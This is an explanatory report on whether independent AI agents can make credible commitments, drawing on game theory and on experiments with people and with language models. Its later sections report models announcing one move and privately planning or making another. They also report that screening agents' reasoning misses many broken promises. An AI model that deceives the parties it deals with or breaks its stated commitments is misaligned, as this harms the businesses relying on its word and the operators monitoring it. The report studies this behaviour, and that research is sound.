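# Could a shared language of intent and assurance let independent AI systems make credible commitments to each other?

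## The problem of promises between AI systems

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that acts for a person or an organisation, such as by placing orders, moving money or replying to other agents. Agents with different owners have begun to bargain with one another, and most bargains contain promises. An agent can easily make a promise it doesn't intend to keep, so the agent that receives it needs some reason to rely on it. One suggestion is a common language in which agents state what they intend and assure each other that they will not cheat. Whether that would help depends on whether both agents mean the same thing by a message and whether the listener has grounds to believe it. People often confuse these two conditions.

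Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators to make supplier deals with binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents negotiated for both buyers and sellers. They represented 69 of the company's employees in an office marketplace and struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without a human approving any of them. But the organisers had promised that the exchanges would take place, and the employees later met and swapped the goods. The agents therefore did not have to judge whether the other side would deliver.

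Suppose there are no organisers. A pump maker's purchasing agent needs 4,000 bearings, and the purchasing agent of a tractor maker, an unrelated company, has that many to spare. They agree on a price in seconds, but one company has to go first. If the pump maker pays first, the tractor maker can keep the money and sell the bearings to somebody else. If the tractor maker ships first, the pump maker can keep the bearings and dispute the invoice.

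Human firms mostly settle by custom whether delivery or payment comes first. The supplier ships and the buyer pays within 30 days, an arrangement that still dominates, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026). Payment systems for agents tend to reverse the order. With x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for a web request in digital dollars, the buyer pays before getting a response. *TessPay* (2026) considers this a poor fit for expensive purchases. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) similarly argues that an instant, final transfer suits a small payment for data but leaves no room to hold the money until the goods arrive.

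### Intention, promise, assurance, threat, commitment

If the tractor maker's agent writes that it plans to ship on Tuesday, it has reported an intention, which it remains free to change. If it writes that it will ship on Tuesday provided the pump maker pays today, it has made a promise. It has committed to doing something the listener wants, in this case in return for payment. An assurance is a statement that the speaker will not harm or exploit the listener, often on condition that the listener does its part, for example that nobody else will get these bearings if the payment arrives today. A threat announces something unwanted that will happen if the listener fails to comply, such as "You will get no more bearings until you pay last month's invoice."

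All of these are messages, whereas a commitment is an arrangement that makes an agent do what it said even if it would later prefer not to, or ensures that it still prefers to. The economist Thomas Schelling, who developed much of the theory with wage bargaining and nuclear deterrence in mind, used the terms slightly differently. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) treats a promise as itself a commitment to the other party, which a bargain needs whenever it "leaves any incentive to cheat". Here "promise" means only the words, because the listener wants to know whether anything stands behind them.

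In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. Instead, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see this. But the commitment is weak if the bet is easy to cancel, and Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it.

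A bet is one of several ways to make a commitment credible. Schelling counts as commitment any move that removes the option of backing out, hands the final decision to someone with their own motive to carry out the commitment, or increases what the promiser would lose by backing out. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) adds that a reputation can serve as collateral, because it is valuable and cheating damages it.

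In this report, a statement is credible if a listener who knows the speaker's incentives and abilities has good reason to believe it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that its maker will follow through. That definition is too weak here because the victim of a fraud also believes that the other party will follow through.

Courts give companies reasons to believe each other's promises. Schelling remarks that a corporation's "right" to be sued is really the power to make a promise, because without it nobody would lend to the corporation or sign a contract with it. According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), AI agents lack that power because nobody can sue them and they face no meaningful consequence for breach beyond termination. This is true of the software, but the company that runs it may well be responsible for a deal, though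 how far is unsettled. Anthropic wrote that the legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) lists verifying that an agent has authority to act for its user among the open problems.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

Assurances matter even between adversaries. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argues that "any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances". A gunman's threat to shoot if you take one more step gives you a reason to stop only if you also believe that he won't shoot you if you do.

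A small game from Schelling's earlier book illustrates this with numbers. The target of a threat first complies or defies, and the threatener then punishes or spares it. If the target defies, sparing it gives the target 5 and the threatener 2, while punishing it gives each 1. If the target complies, sparing it gives each 4, while punishing it gives the target 0 and the threatener 5.

If neither side is bound, the target defies, because the threatener would then rather let it go and get 2 than punish it and get 1. If the threatener binds itself only to punish defiance, the target gets 1 by defying and 0 by complying, because the threatener is still free to punish compliance and would gain by doing so. The target therefore still defies, even though the threat is credible. It complies only if the threatener also binds itself to spare a target that complies, because it then gets 4 by complying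 and 1 by defying. By giving up the option to punish compliance, the threatener gets 4 instead of the 2 it would get if neither side were bound.

Strength does not solve this problem and can worsen it. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that in disputes between states, greater power makes threats more credible and assurances less so, which is why powerful states need a reputation for restraint. The same reasoning should apply to a large buyer's agent that can ruin a small supplier. The supplier believes the threat but doubts that giving in will end the dispute.

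### Two games

Game theorists describe such situations by listing each player's possible choices and giving each player a numerical payoff for every combination of choices. The more a player likes a result, the higher that player's payoff. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to switch. The tables below show two games that recur throughout the study of promises, with the pump maker's payoff first in each cell.

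The sale of the bearings fits the prisoner's dilemma. The buyer cooperates by paying, and the seller by shipping, as agreed. Either one defects by keeping what it has.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Tractor maker cooperates | Tractor maker defects |
|---|---|---|
| Pump maker cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Pump maker defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The pump maker and the tractor maker each get 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Taking turns does not help, because if the pump maker pays first, the tractor maker earns 3 by keeping the bearings but 2 by shipping them. The pump maker foresees this and does not pay. Schelling concludes from a game of this form that when players move in turn, only the second mover has to be able to bind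 itself, because the other can then safely go first. If they move at the same time, both have to be able to bind themselves.

A penalty for defection changes the outcome only if it exceeds 1, the gain from cheating. With a smaller penalty, a system would still come out ahead by defecting.

Announcements alone do little to produce cooperation in this game, at least among people. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), students in Barcelona played a prisoner's dilemma for money after one player in each pair sent the other a written note about their intended move. In 79% of cases the note announced cooperation, but only about one in ten of those senders then cooperated, and the players who received such a note were no more trusting.

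The stag hunt, which has a different structure, is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Suppose the two manufacturers could leave their current suppliers and jointly order from a better one that accepts only their combined volume.

| Stag hunt | Tractor maker hunts (joins) | Tractor maker stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Pump maker hunts (joins) | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
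| Pump maker stays safe | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Charness credits these payoffs to the game theorist Robert Aumann. Here neither firm wants to cheat a partner who joins, since joining brings it 9 and staying safe brings 8. It is an equilibrium for both firms to join, but also for both to stay safe, because a firm that joins alone gets nothing. The obstacle is doubt about whether the partner will join. If the pump maker thinks that the tractor maker will join with probability *p*, joining brings it 9*p* on average, and staying safe brings 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), which is 7 + *p*. Joining is better only when *p* is above 7/8, so an agent that is 80% sure of its partner does better by staying safe.

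In the stag hunt, a promise has to make the listener confident enough in the speaker to cooperate. If the listener believes the promise, the speaker has every reason to keep it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the speaker gains by breaking its promise whether or not the listener believes it, so something must change the payoffs to make the promise credible. A separate theory deals with how far talk alone can go in either game.

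### The claim, premise by premise

The hope that a shared language would let independent AI systems make credible commitments rests on five premises.

1. The systems share meanings. If "ship on Tuesday" means leaving the warehouse to one agent and reaching the dock to the other, they have no agreement to keep.
2. The language can express conditional future acts, such as shipping by Tuesday if the payment clears by Monday noon.
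3. The speaker is sincere: it does plan to do what it says.
4. The speaker stays bound when its incentives change.
5. The listener can tell that the speaker is sincere and bound.

A well-designed language could secure the first two. It is hard to see how such a language alone could secure the others, because a dishonest agent can produce any sentence that an honest one can.

The gap between premises 3 and 4 is easy to miss. An honest report of an intention is a forecast, not yet a commitment. It may be well worth having, but it holds only as long as the reasons behind the plan do. Suppose the tractor maker's agent honestly reports on Friday that it will ship on Tuesday. On Monday a third company offers double the price, and the agent changes its plan. The agent never lied, but the pump maker still has no bearings. Schelling noticed that governments, too, have made threats sincerely and then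 changed their minds "when the chips were down".

Sincerity may not even be necessary. If a warehouse holds the bearings and releases them automatically on payment, and the pump maker can check this arrangement, then the private plans of the tractor maker's agent no longer matter. The argument therefore depends mostly on premises 4 and 5.

Premise 5 is also difficult to meet because the listener must be able to tell whether the speaker has kept its word. A penalty for breach is useless if nobody can detect the breach. Schelling's remedy is to write the bargain in terms of something observable, even when that is not what the parties care about, as when a firm pays a salesman for sales rather than effort. Software does not remove the problem. In the system that Mohammadkhani and colleagues designed, a signed receipt triggers payment to the seller. The receipt proves that the company operating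 the system reported a delivery, but they state that it does not prove the seller delivered anything.

### How AI systems differ from people

Most of this theory was developed for people, firms and states, and AI agents break some of its assumptions. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that developers can copy, branch and fine-tune an agent (train it further so that it behaves differently), which makes it unclear what counts as the same agent over time. This can weaken reputation as a reason to keep promises. A person who cheats keeps the bad reputation, but an agent might not particularly care about the reputation of whatever continues it, and its owner might have since replaced it with another model. Replacement does less damage when the reputation at stake is the company's rather than the model's.

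Other differences make trust easier. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that one can run several copies of an AI, erase its memory or inspect its source code. Nothing comparable is possible with a human negotiator. An agent could, for example, bind itself to delete whatever private information the other side reveals. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and so predict its move. They proved that if distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation makes possible equilibria that are better for both players. They also found games in which simulation leaves both strictly worse off.

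Another problem is that the operator, the person or company that runs the agent, can overrule it. Human agents have superiors too, and Schelling saw how this could strengthen a commitment. For example, a buyer whose board has authorised $16,000 and will not meet again for months cannot be talked up to $17,000. This works because the instructions are hard to change and the seller knows it. But an AI agent's operator may be able to rewrite its instructions in a moment, unseen by the other side, so a commitment that binds only the agent is worth little.

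Operators still have good reasons to want the freedom to cancel their agents' commitments. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that misunderstands its user and commits money to a project the user does not support, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that commitments by AI systems can rule out recourse when the stakes are high. But if the tractor maker can cancel its agent's mistakes, it can also cancel the order for bearings, even if that order was not a mistake.

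## When a costless statement of intent can be believed

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be checked by the listener on receipt. Most of what one company's agent writes to another's is cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think that some cheap talk can still be believed. A message has no direct effect on anybody's payoff, but the listener acts on it, and the speaker has no reason to lie if a misinformed listener would do something that hurts the speaker too.

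In their first example, a company has one job that demands high ability and another that suits low ability. Sally knows her ability, but the company does not. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job either way, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

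### How much a biased speaker can convey

In most business, the two sides' interests overlap only partly. Crawford and Sobel modelled this case in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender who knows a number that matters to both sides sends a message about it to a receiver, who then chooses an action. They proved that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals the number lies in.

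Suppose the pump maker buys its 4,000 bearings new from a manufacturer and has to decide how many spares to order with them. The manufacturer's agent knows *t*, the fraction of the bearings that will fail within a year, but the pump maker considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Let *a* be the number of spares ordered, as a fraction of 4,000. The pump maker's loss is (*a* − *t*)², so it wants exactly as many spares as it will need. The manufacturer's loss is (*a* − *t* − 0.1)². Its bias of 0.1 means it always wants the pump maker to order 400 spares too many.

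The agent cannot credibly name an exact figure. If the pump maker believed the figure, the agent would add 400 to it. If the pump maker subtracted 400 to allow for this, the agent would add 800, and so on. But Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument assumes messages must be precise. A vague message can be credible, because the agent may then be able to exaggerate only by more than it wants to.

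Suppose the agent says "few" when *t* is below some cut-off *x* and "many" when it is above.

1. If the pump maker hears "few", it knows that *t* lies between 0 and *x*, so it orders the average, *x*/2. If it hears "many", it orders (1 + *x*)/2.
2. When *t* is exactly *x*, the agent must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise it would also prefer the wrong message for some values of *t* close to *x*.
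3. At that point the agent's ideal order is *x* + 0.1, so this must lie halfway between the two possible orders: (1 + 2*x*)/4 = *x* + 0.1. The solution is *x* = 0.3.

"Few" therefore means up to 1,200 failures and leads to an order of 600 spares, while "many" leads to an order of 2,600. Suppose 800 bearings will fail and the agent wants an order of 1,200. The order will be 600 too small for the agent if it says "few" and 1,400 too large if it says "many", so it truthfully says "few", even though it is biased and nobody will punish it for lying.

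Three messages are too many. Dean's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2017) derive the general rule that each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three intervals would have lengths of *L*, *L* + 0.4 and *L* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 however small *L* is, so they do not fit. With a bias of *b*, the agent can use *N* messages only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven messages, while with a bias of 0.25 or more the agent can convey nothing.

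Even two vague messages help both sides considerably. Without any information, the pump maker orders 2,000 spares and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With two messages, its average loss falls to about 0.031, and the manufacturer's falls by the same amount. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of the theory, adds that under a further assumption, which standard examples satisfy, both sides do better on average in equilibria with more messages, and closer interests allow more messages.

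A larger vocabulary would not help, because the bias limits how much the pump maker can learn. Even if the two agents shared a language with an exact term for every number from 0 to 4,000, the pump maker would still learn only whether the number of failures is above or below 1,200.

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, showed that in this model a small chance of garbling the message can improve the outcome for almost any sender bias. They trace the idea to an example by the game theorist Roger Myerson, in which a carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation holds. If it doesn't, the receiver can't be sure of the other situation, because the bird may have got lost. In Myerson's game this doubt makes communication possible where a reliable messenger would have been useless.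 But noise never leads a biased sender to reveal everything.

### Why a listener can always ignore the message

Each of these games also has what economists call a "babbling" equilibrium, in which talk has no effect. Suppose the pump maker orders 2,000 spares whatever it hears. The agent then has no reason to match its words to the facts and may as well pick them at random. If it does, the pump maker is right to ignore them. This is an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing alone.

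The argument doesn't depend on the bias, so a babbling equilibrium exists even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. In the basic theory, words get their meaning only from how the players use them. Farrell and Rabin observe that Sally could just as well say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, as long as the company knows the code.

Farrell and Rabin nevertheless find babbling absurd between people who speak the same language and have no reason to deceive each other. People start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Under what Farrell and Rabin call the "rich-language assumption", a listener may disbelieve a message but will not fail to understand it.

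A shared language could make this assumption hold for AI systems from different developers. This would help because agents with the same interests can still fail to cooperate if one cannot interpret the other. But babbling would remain an equilibrium, since an agent can understand a message and still disregard it. The developers would also have to build agents that start from a message's literal meaning.

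Adding expressions to a language can even leave the listener worse off. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, only Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells the company, it hires her for that task, and she gets 2 and the company 5. If she keeps the secret, it hires her as a better-paid manager who chooses the task herself, and each gets 3. She tells in one equilibrium, but this requires the company to interpret everything she might say, including a refusal to answer, as naming one of the tasks. Once she can say "I won't tell you" and be sure the company understands, she has no reason to reveal anything. The designers of a language for agents could leave out any way to decline to answer, but this would work only on agents that cannot switch to plain English.

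### Two tests for a stated plan

An agent's message does not change how many bearings will fail. But a speaker who says "I will ship on Tuesday" can still decide whether to make that true, and the listener's reaction may affect the decision. Farrell and Rabin therefore propose two tests for messages about plans.

- A message is self-committing if the speaker, once it expects the listener to believe the message, wants to carry it out.
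- A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

Their example is a couple, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and are about to drive off in separate cars. Susan says she is going to a particular restaurant. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too, which makes the message self-committing. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe the message, which makes it self-signalling. Roberto can therefore rely on her without knowing whether she is honest.

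When the listener believes a self-committing message, the message is a commitment, because the speaker then still prefers to do what it said. The incentive comes from the listener's response, so no court or deposit is involved.

The sale of the bearings, a prisoner's dilemma, fails both tests. Even if the pump maker believes "I will ship" and pays, the tractor maker earns more by keeping the bearings, so the message is not self-committing. It is not self-signalling either, because a tractor maker that plans to keep the bearings still wants the message to be believed, since it gets 3 instead of 1 if the pump maker pays. Rewording the promise does not change these payoffs.

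People cooperate somewhat more than this analysis suggests. Agranov's survey of experiments, *Communication in Games*, finds that bare announcements of a planned move have little or no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, but that free conversation raises cooperation, especially face to face. Farrell and Rabin suspect that many people get something besides money out of cooperating with a partner who also cooperates, which would make the game one of coordination for those people. A developer might train an agent to have such a preference, but another company's agent would need evidence of it, which the promise itself does not provide.

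### Aumann's objection

The stag hunt looks more promising. In this game, the two manufacturers can jointly order from a better supplier, but a firm that joins alone gets nothing. Suppose the tractor maker's agent says "I will join". The message is self-committing because, if the pump maker believes it, the pump maker will join too, and the tractor maker then gets 9 by joining and 8 by staying.

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that this is not enough. A tractor maker that has decided to stay safe gets 8 if the pump maker joins and 7 if it does not, so it will say "I will join" to persuade the pump maker to join. A tractor maker that does intend to join sends the same message, so the message is not self-signalling, even though it is self-committing. An agreement to join therefore, in Aumann's words, "conveys no information about what the players will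 do".

The objection depends on the payoff of 8 to a firm that stays behind when the other joins. The firm might get 8 because its current supplier, having lost one customer, offers the remaining one a discount. Suppose the supplier instead raises its price to make up for the lost volume, and the firm gets 6. A tractor maker that plans to stay behind now gets 6 if the pump maker joins and 7 if it does not, so it has no reason to say "I will join". A tractor maker that plans to join still wants the pump maker to believe it, because it gets 9 if the pump maker joins and 0 if it does not. With this payoff, the statement "I will join" passes both tests.

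The change also lowers how confident the listener must be to join. If the tractor maker joins with probability *p*, the pump maker now gets 7 − *p* on average by staying, instead of 7 + *p*, so joining is better when *p* is above 70% rather than 87.5%.

### How people respond to such messages

Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument strong but suspected that talk would help anyway. Charness designed his Barcelona experiment to test this. In the main sessions, one player in each pair completed the written sentence "I intend to play" with one of the two options, the partner read it, and both then chose. They played ten rounds, changing partners within groups of six. In all three versions of the stag hunt that Charness used, a player who stayed safe gained if the partner hunted, as Aumann's argument requires. Players announced hunting in 95% of the notes, and both players hunted in 86% of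 cases, compared with only 16% without notes.

These people evidently did not ignore a self-serving message. But Farrell had suggested that the order might matter, because Aumann's argument is most persuasive when the speaker chooses a move before speaking. Charness tested this by having 36 other people play one of the three games with the order reversed, so that the sender chose a move before writing the note. Although 82% of the notes still announced hunting, only 57% of the people who wrote them had chosen to hunt, and both players hunted in 38% of cases. Two of the six groups hunted almost all the time, and two others soon almost stopped hunting.

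Whether the speaker chooses before or after sending the message doesn't affect the payoffs, but it may change how people see the situation. A speaker who has yet to choose and expects to be believed does best by hunting, while one who has already chosen to stay safe can only gain by lying. An AI agent whose operator fixed its plan before negotiations began is like the speaker who has already chosen, and the other side usually cannot tell whether the plan was fixed in advance.

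*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports a much less encouraging result. Half of the 160 participants in its main experiment could announce their plans, which they did simultaneously by computer before choosing. Each played ten rounds, with a new partner every time. Hunting together earned each player 1,000 points, and hunting alone earned nothing. In one game, staying safe earned 800 points whatever the partner did, so a player who planned to stay safe had nothing to gain from misleading the partner. When both players announced hunting in this game, both hunted 137 times out of 148. In the other game, staying safe earned 900 points if the partner hunted and 700 if not, so a player who planned to stay safe gained by getting the partner to hunt. When both players announced hunting in that game, both hunted only 32 times out of 130.

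Clark and colleagues also tried a third game with payoffs like those in the altered stag hunt. A player who stayed safe earned only 700 points if the partner hunted, but 900 if both stayed safe. Players kept 18 of 25 agreements to hunt and 21 of 22 agreements to stay safe. An announcement of hunting passes both tests in this game, which makes it believable, but only about half of the announcements were for hunting. The researchers suspect that 900 points for staying safe was too close to the 1,000 for hunting together to make the risk attractive.

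### Why the two experiments differ

Different payoffs do not explain why talk worked well in Barcelona and badly in Manchester. When Charness repeated his experiment with the payoffs from Clark and colleagues' second game, both players hunted in 84% of cases. He lists other possible reasons: in Barcelona only one player sent a message, and it was handwritten, and students in the two cities may have had different expectations of one another.

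*Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024) compared one-way and two-way messages in an online experiment with 136 people, about 20 in each version. The table shows how often both players hunted. Agranov's figures are for the last five of 15 rounds.

| Experiment | Who sent messages | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness, three stag hunts | One player | 16% | 86% |
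| Charness, sender chooses before writing | One player | 13% | 38% |
| Clark and colleagues, nothing to gain by misleading | Both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's type of game | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Agranov | One player | 20% | 90% |
| Agranov | Both players | 20% | 51% |

One speaker therefore did better than two, but this probably explains only part of the gap. When both players could send messages in Agranov's experiment, 62% of pairs both announced hunting, and players hunted only when both had announced it. This implies that about four in five of these agreements held, compared with a quarter in Manchester. Two speakers can also do better than one. In an earlier experiment that Charness describes, which used the first of the Manchester games, both players hunted in 53% of cases after one-way messages and in 90% after two-way messages.

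Expectations may explain much of the rest. With the payoffs of the second Manchester game, hunting is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 87.5% likely to hunt. When Charness used these payoffs, 89% of the senders who announced hunting did hunt, which was just enough to justify believing them. In Manchester, players who had exchanged promises to hunt kept them about half the time, so their partners were right to play safe. Either trust or distrust can therefore persist in the same game. A newcomer would have to know how speakers in that population usually behave, because it couldn't infer this from the message or the payoffs.

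Talk also helps less when the benefits are unequal. In a second game that Agranov ran, only one of the two players gained from hunting together. Both hunted in 2% of cases without messages, and in 27% or 28% with them. The main reason for the smaller effect was that fewer people proposed hunting, and a shared language can hardly help when players don't propose cooperating. Less than half of the one-way messages announced hunting, compared with 92% when both players stood to gain.

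### Which premises a language can secure

A well-designed language could provide shared meanings and a way to express conditional acts in any game, but whether a message satisfies the other three premises depends on the payoffs.

| Game | Is the speaker sincere? | Does it stay bound? | Can the listener tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | No reason to be | No | No |
| Stag hunt, 8 for staying safe alone | Not necessarily | Yes, if it expects the listener to believe it | Only from experience with similar speakers |
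| Stag hunt, 6 for staying safe alone | Yes | Yes, if it expects the listener to believe it | Yes, if it knows the payoffs |

When a message passes both tests, a common language may be all that two agents need. They could use it to agree on a delivery slot or a data format, or to place a joint order with a supplier if an agent that stays out while the other orders does badly enough. They do not need a penalty or access to each other's code.

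But such a commitment lasts only as long as the payoffs that created it, and a better offer from another supplier can change them. The listener also has to know the payoffs, and claims about them are as hard to trust as statements of intent. The tractor maker's agent could say that its company has no use for the bearings and no other buyer, so it would gain nothing by keeping them. If this is true, the pump maker can safely pay first. But a tractor maker that did have another buyer would also want the pump maker to believe this.

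## Whether current AI agents keep the promises they announce

Farrell and Rabin's two tests predict when an agent that cares only about its payoffs will keep its word. People do not always behave as the tests predict, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so only experiments can show how AI agents behave. In several 2026 experiments, researchers let models send messages and then act differently, with no penalty for either.

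### How often models depart from an announcement

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models from six developers in six games that economists often study.

| Game | Choice | What a player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Enjoyment of the dish, minus an equal share of the whole bill |
| El Farol bar | Go or stay at home | 10 at the bar if fewer than half go, −5 if more do, 0 at home |
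| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering; otherwise 1 if somebody else does, −5 if nobody does |
| Tragedy of the commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | The catch, or nothing if the group takes more than three fish per player |
| Public goods | Pay 0 to 5 tokens into a pool | The tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times the pool |
| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice one's own |

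In each test, a single model read the rules, a sentence stating what it had "publicly announced", and a count of what the other players had announced. It then chose its move. The researchers tested every combination of announcements in groups of three, four and five players. They asked each model five times per combination and used its most common answer.

On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. The rate was lowest for Qwen3-30B (29.4%) and highest for Gemini 3 Flash (68.2%), with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 56.6% and GPT-5 at 63.9%.

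A model whose moves were unrelated to its announcements would depart from them 66.7% of the time, because its move would match by chance half the time in the three games with two options and one time in six in the three games with six options. GPT-5-mini departed from its announcements exactly 66.7% of the time. The average of 56.6% therefore suggests that the announcements influenced most of the models a little and some hardly at all.

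Many of these departures would not bother anybody. Suppose three players share the lake, which can support a total catch of nine. The model has announced two fish, and the other two players have announced four each. If all three keep their word, they take ten fish, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If the model catches one fish instead, it earns 1 and saves the others' catch. The model broke its word 72.9% of the time on average when it could gain in this way without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when it could gain at the group's expense.

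The second figure is closer to the risk a business partner faces. An agent that announces two fish is stating an intention, and it has not necessarily cheated anyone if it changes its plan after learning what the others will do.

### Announcements that the models never made

A more serious objection is that the models had not made the announcements they broke. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned announcement would probably break its own.

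It is not obvious whether a model is more likely to keep an announcement it chose than one it was assigned. Someone told that she made a promise she never made has little reason to feel bound by it. A model that chooses its own announcement can also announce what it already plans to do. But it can deliberately choose a false announcement too, which a model with an assigned announcement cannot do.

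A second experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), lets us check whether agents keep the promises they announce. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote their own announcements. Five agents played one of the same six games for ten rounds, each with four steps.

1. Every agent wrote a private plan, stating what it meant to do and what it would announce.
2. The agents made their announcements one after another, each seeing the earlier ones.
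3. Having seen all the announcements, each agent privately chose its move.
4. The agents saw what everybody had done and rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5. Each agent got its own ratings back when it planned the next round.

The first round is most like the earlier experiment, because the agents had no experience of one another yet. When all the agents in a group used the same model, they broke 70% of their announcements in that round, averaged over the six games and three models. Over all ten rounds, the average was 49%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, but it doesn't suggest that models keep their own announcements more often than assigned ones.

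The models in both experiments were also told that their goal was to maximise their payout, and nothing in the rules rewarded an agent for keeping its word. Breaking an announcement was therefore often the way to follow the instructions. An operator could instead tell its agent to keep its promises, but these figures do not show how well the agent would obey. The company on the other side of a deal usually can't see those instructions either.

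### Whether the models notice

For the first experiment, Shi and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.1, to grade the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken announcements. About half of the explanations did not mention the announcement. In a typical example, GPT-5-nano had announced that it would catch one fish but caught five, and its explanation was only that the lake could sustain that catch. About one explanation in six either used a word such as "lie" or "betray" or contained strategic reasoning about the announcement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, wrote in one case that there was "no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

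The models differed widely. GPT-5-mini left the announcement out of 83% of its explanations, compared with 19% for Qwen3-235B. The researchers conclude that the models usually fail by pursuing the payoff without reflection rather than by deliberately deceiving.

That conclusion relies on short texts. The prompt asked for "brief reasoning", and some developers filter the reasoning that their models show, so a model may register its announcement without mentioning it. The grading is also somewhat noisy. In one published example of a broken announcement, Qwen3-30B argues for keeping its word, possibly because the recorded move was the most common of five answers, while the explanation came from one of them.

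The second experiment seems to point the other way. In the games where agents broke their word most often, more than nine in ten broken promises followed a private plan that already stated one move and a different announcement. The prompts probably explain much of this difference, because they required agents to write down both what they would do and what they would say, which made a mismatch hard to overlook.

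Some breaches were unplanned. GPT-5.2 broke 29% of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma, but fewer than one in twenty of these breaches appeared in its private plans. It may have changed its mind after hearing another agent volunteer, since it then no longer needed to volunteer itself.

A company that screens its agent's reasoning for talk of deception would therefore catch some broken promises but miss many others. The tractor maker's agent could compare two prices and sell the bearings to a higher bidder without mentioning the pump maker in its reasoning.

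### The same model in different games

How often agents kept their word depended heavily on the game. The table shows the share of announcements they broke over ten rounds when all five agents used the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
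| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The extremes of 0% and 98.6% that Shi and colleagues attribute to the same model belong to different models, Claude and Llama, though each model's own range is still wide. Llama agents kept nine announcements out of ten in the fishing game, but a buyer who had seen only that result would be badly misled about how they behave in the bar game.

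All three models did comparatively well in the weakest link game, which resembles the version of the stag hunt in which nobody gains by misleading a partner. A player who plans to make little effort gets nothing extra if the others work harder, and a player who expects full effort from everybody else does best by making full effort too. Claude agents kept all 1,000 of their announcements in this game and always made full effort, which earned each of them the maximum of 5 per round.

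GPT agents broke 57% of their announcements in the first round of the same game but only 11% in the last. Even so, they earned just 0.62 per round on average, which suggests that they mostly announced low effort and then delivered it, although the payoffs made an announcement of full effort safe to believe.

An agent can break its announcement and still cooperate. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, which is the cooperative choice. Groups of Llama agents earned 2.99 per player, almost the 3.00 that full cooperation brings. GPT agents broke their announcements about as often, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and they earned 2.00.

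A listener who knew of the Llama agents' habit could have predicted almost every order by reversing the announcement. Farrell and Rabin use "swordfish" and "sauerkraut" to make the same point, that any word will do if the listener knows the code. But the Llama agents did not appear to trust the code themselves, since they gave each other an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5 while cooperating nearly all the time.

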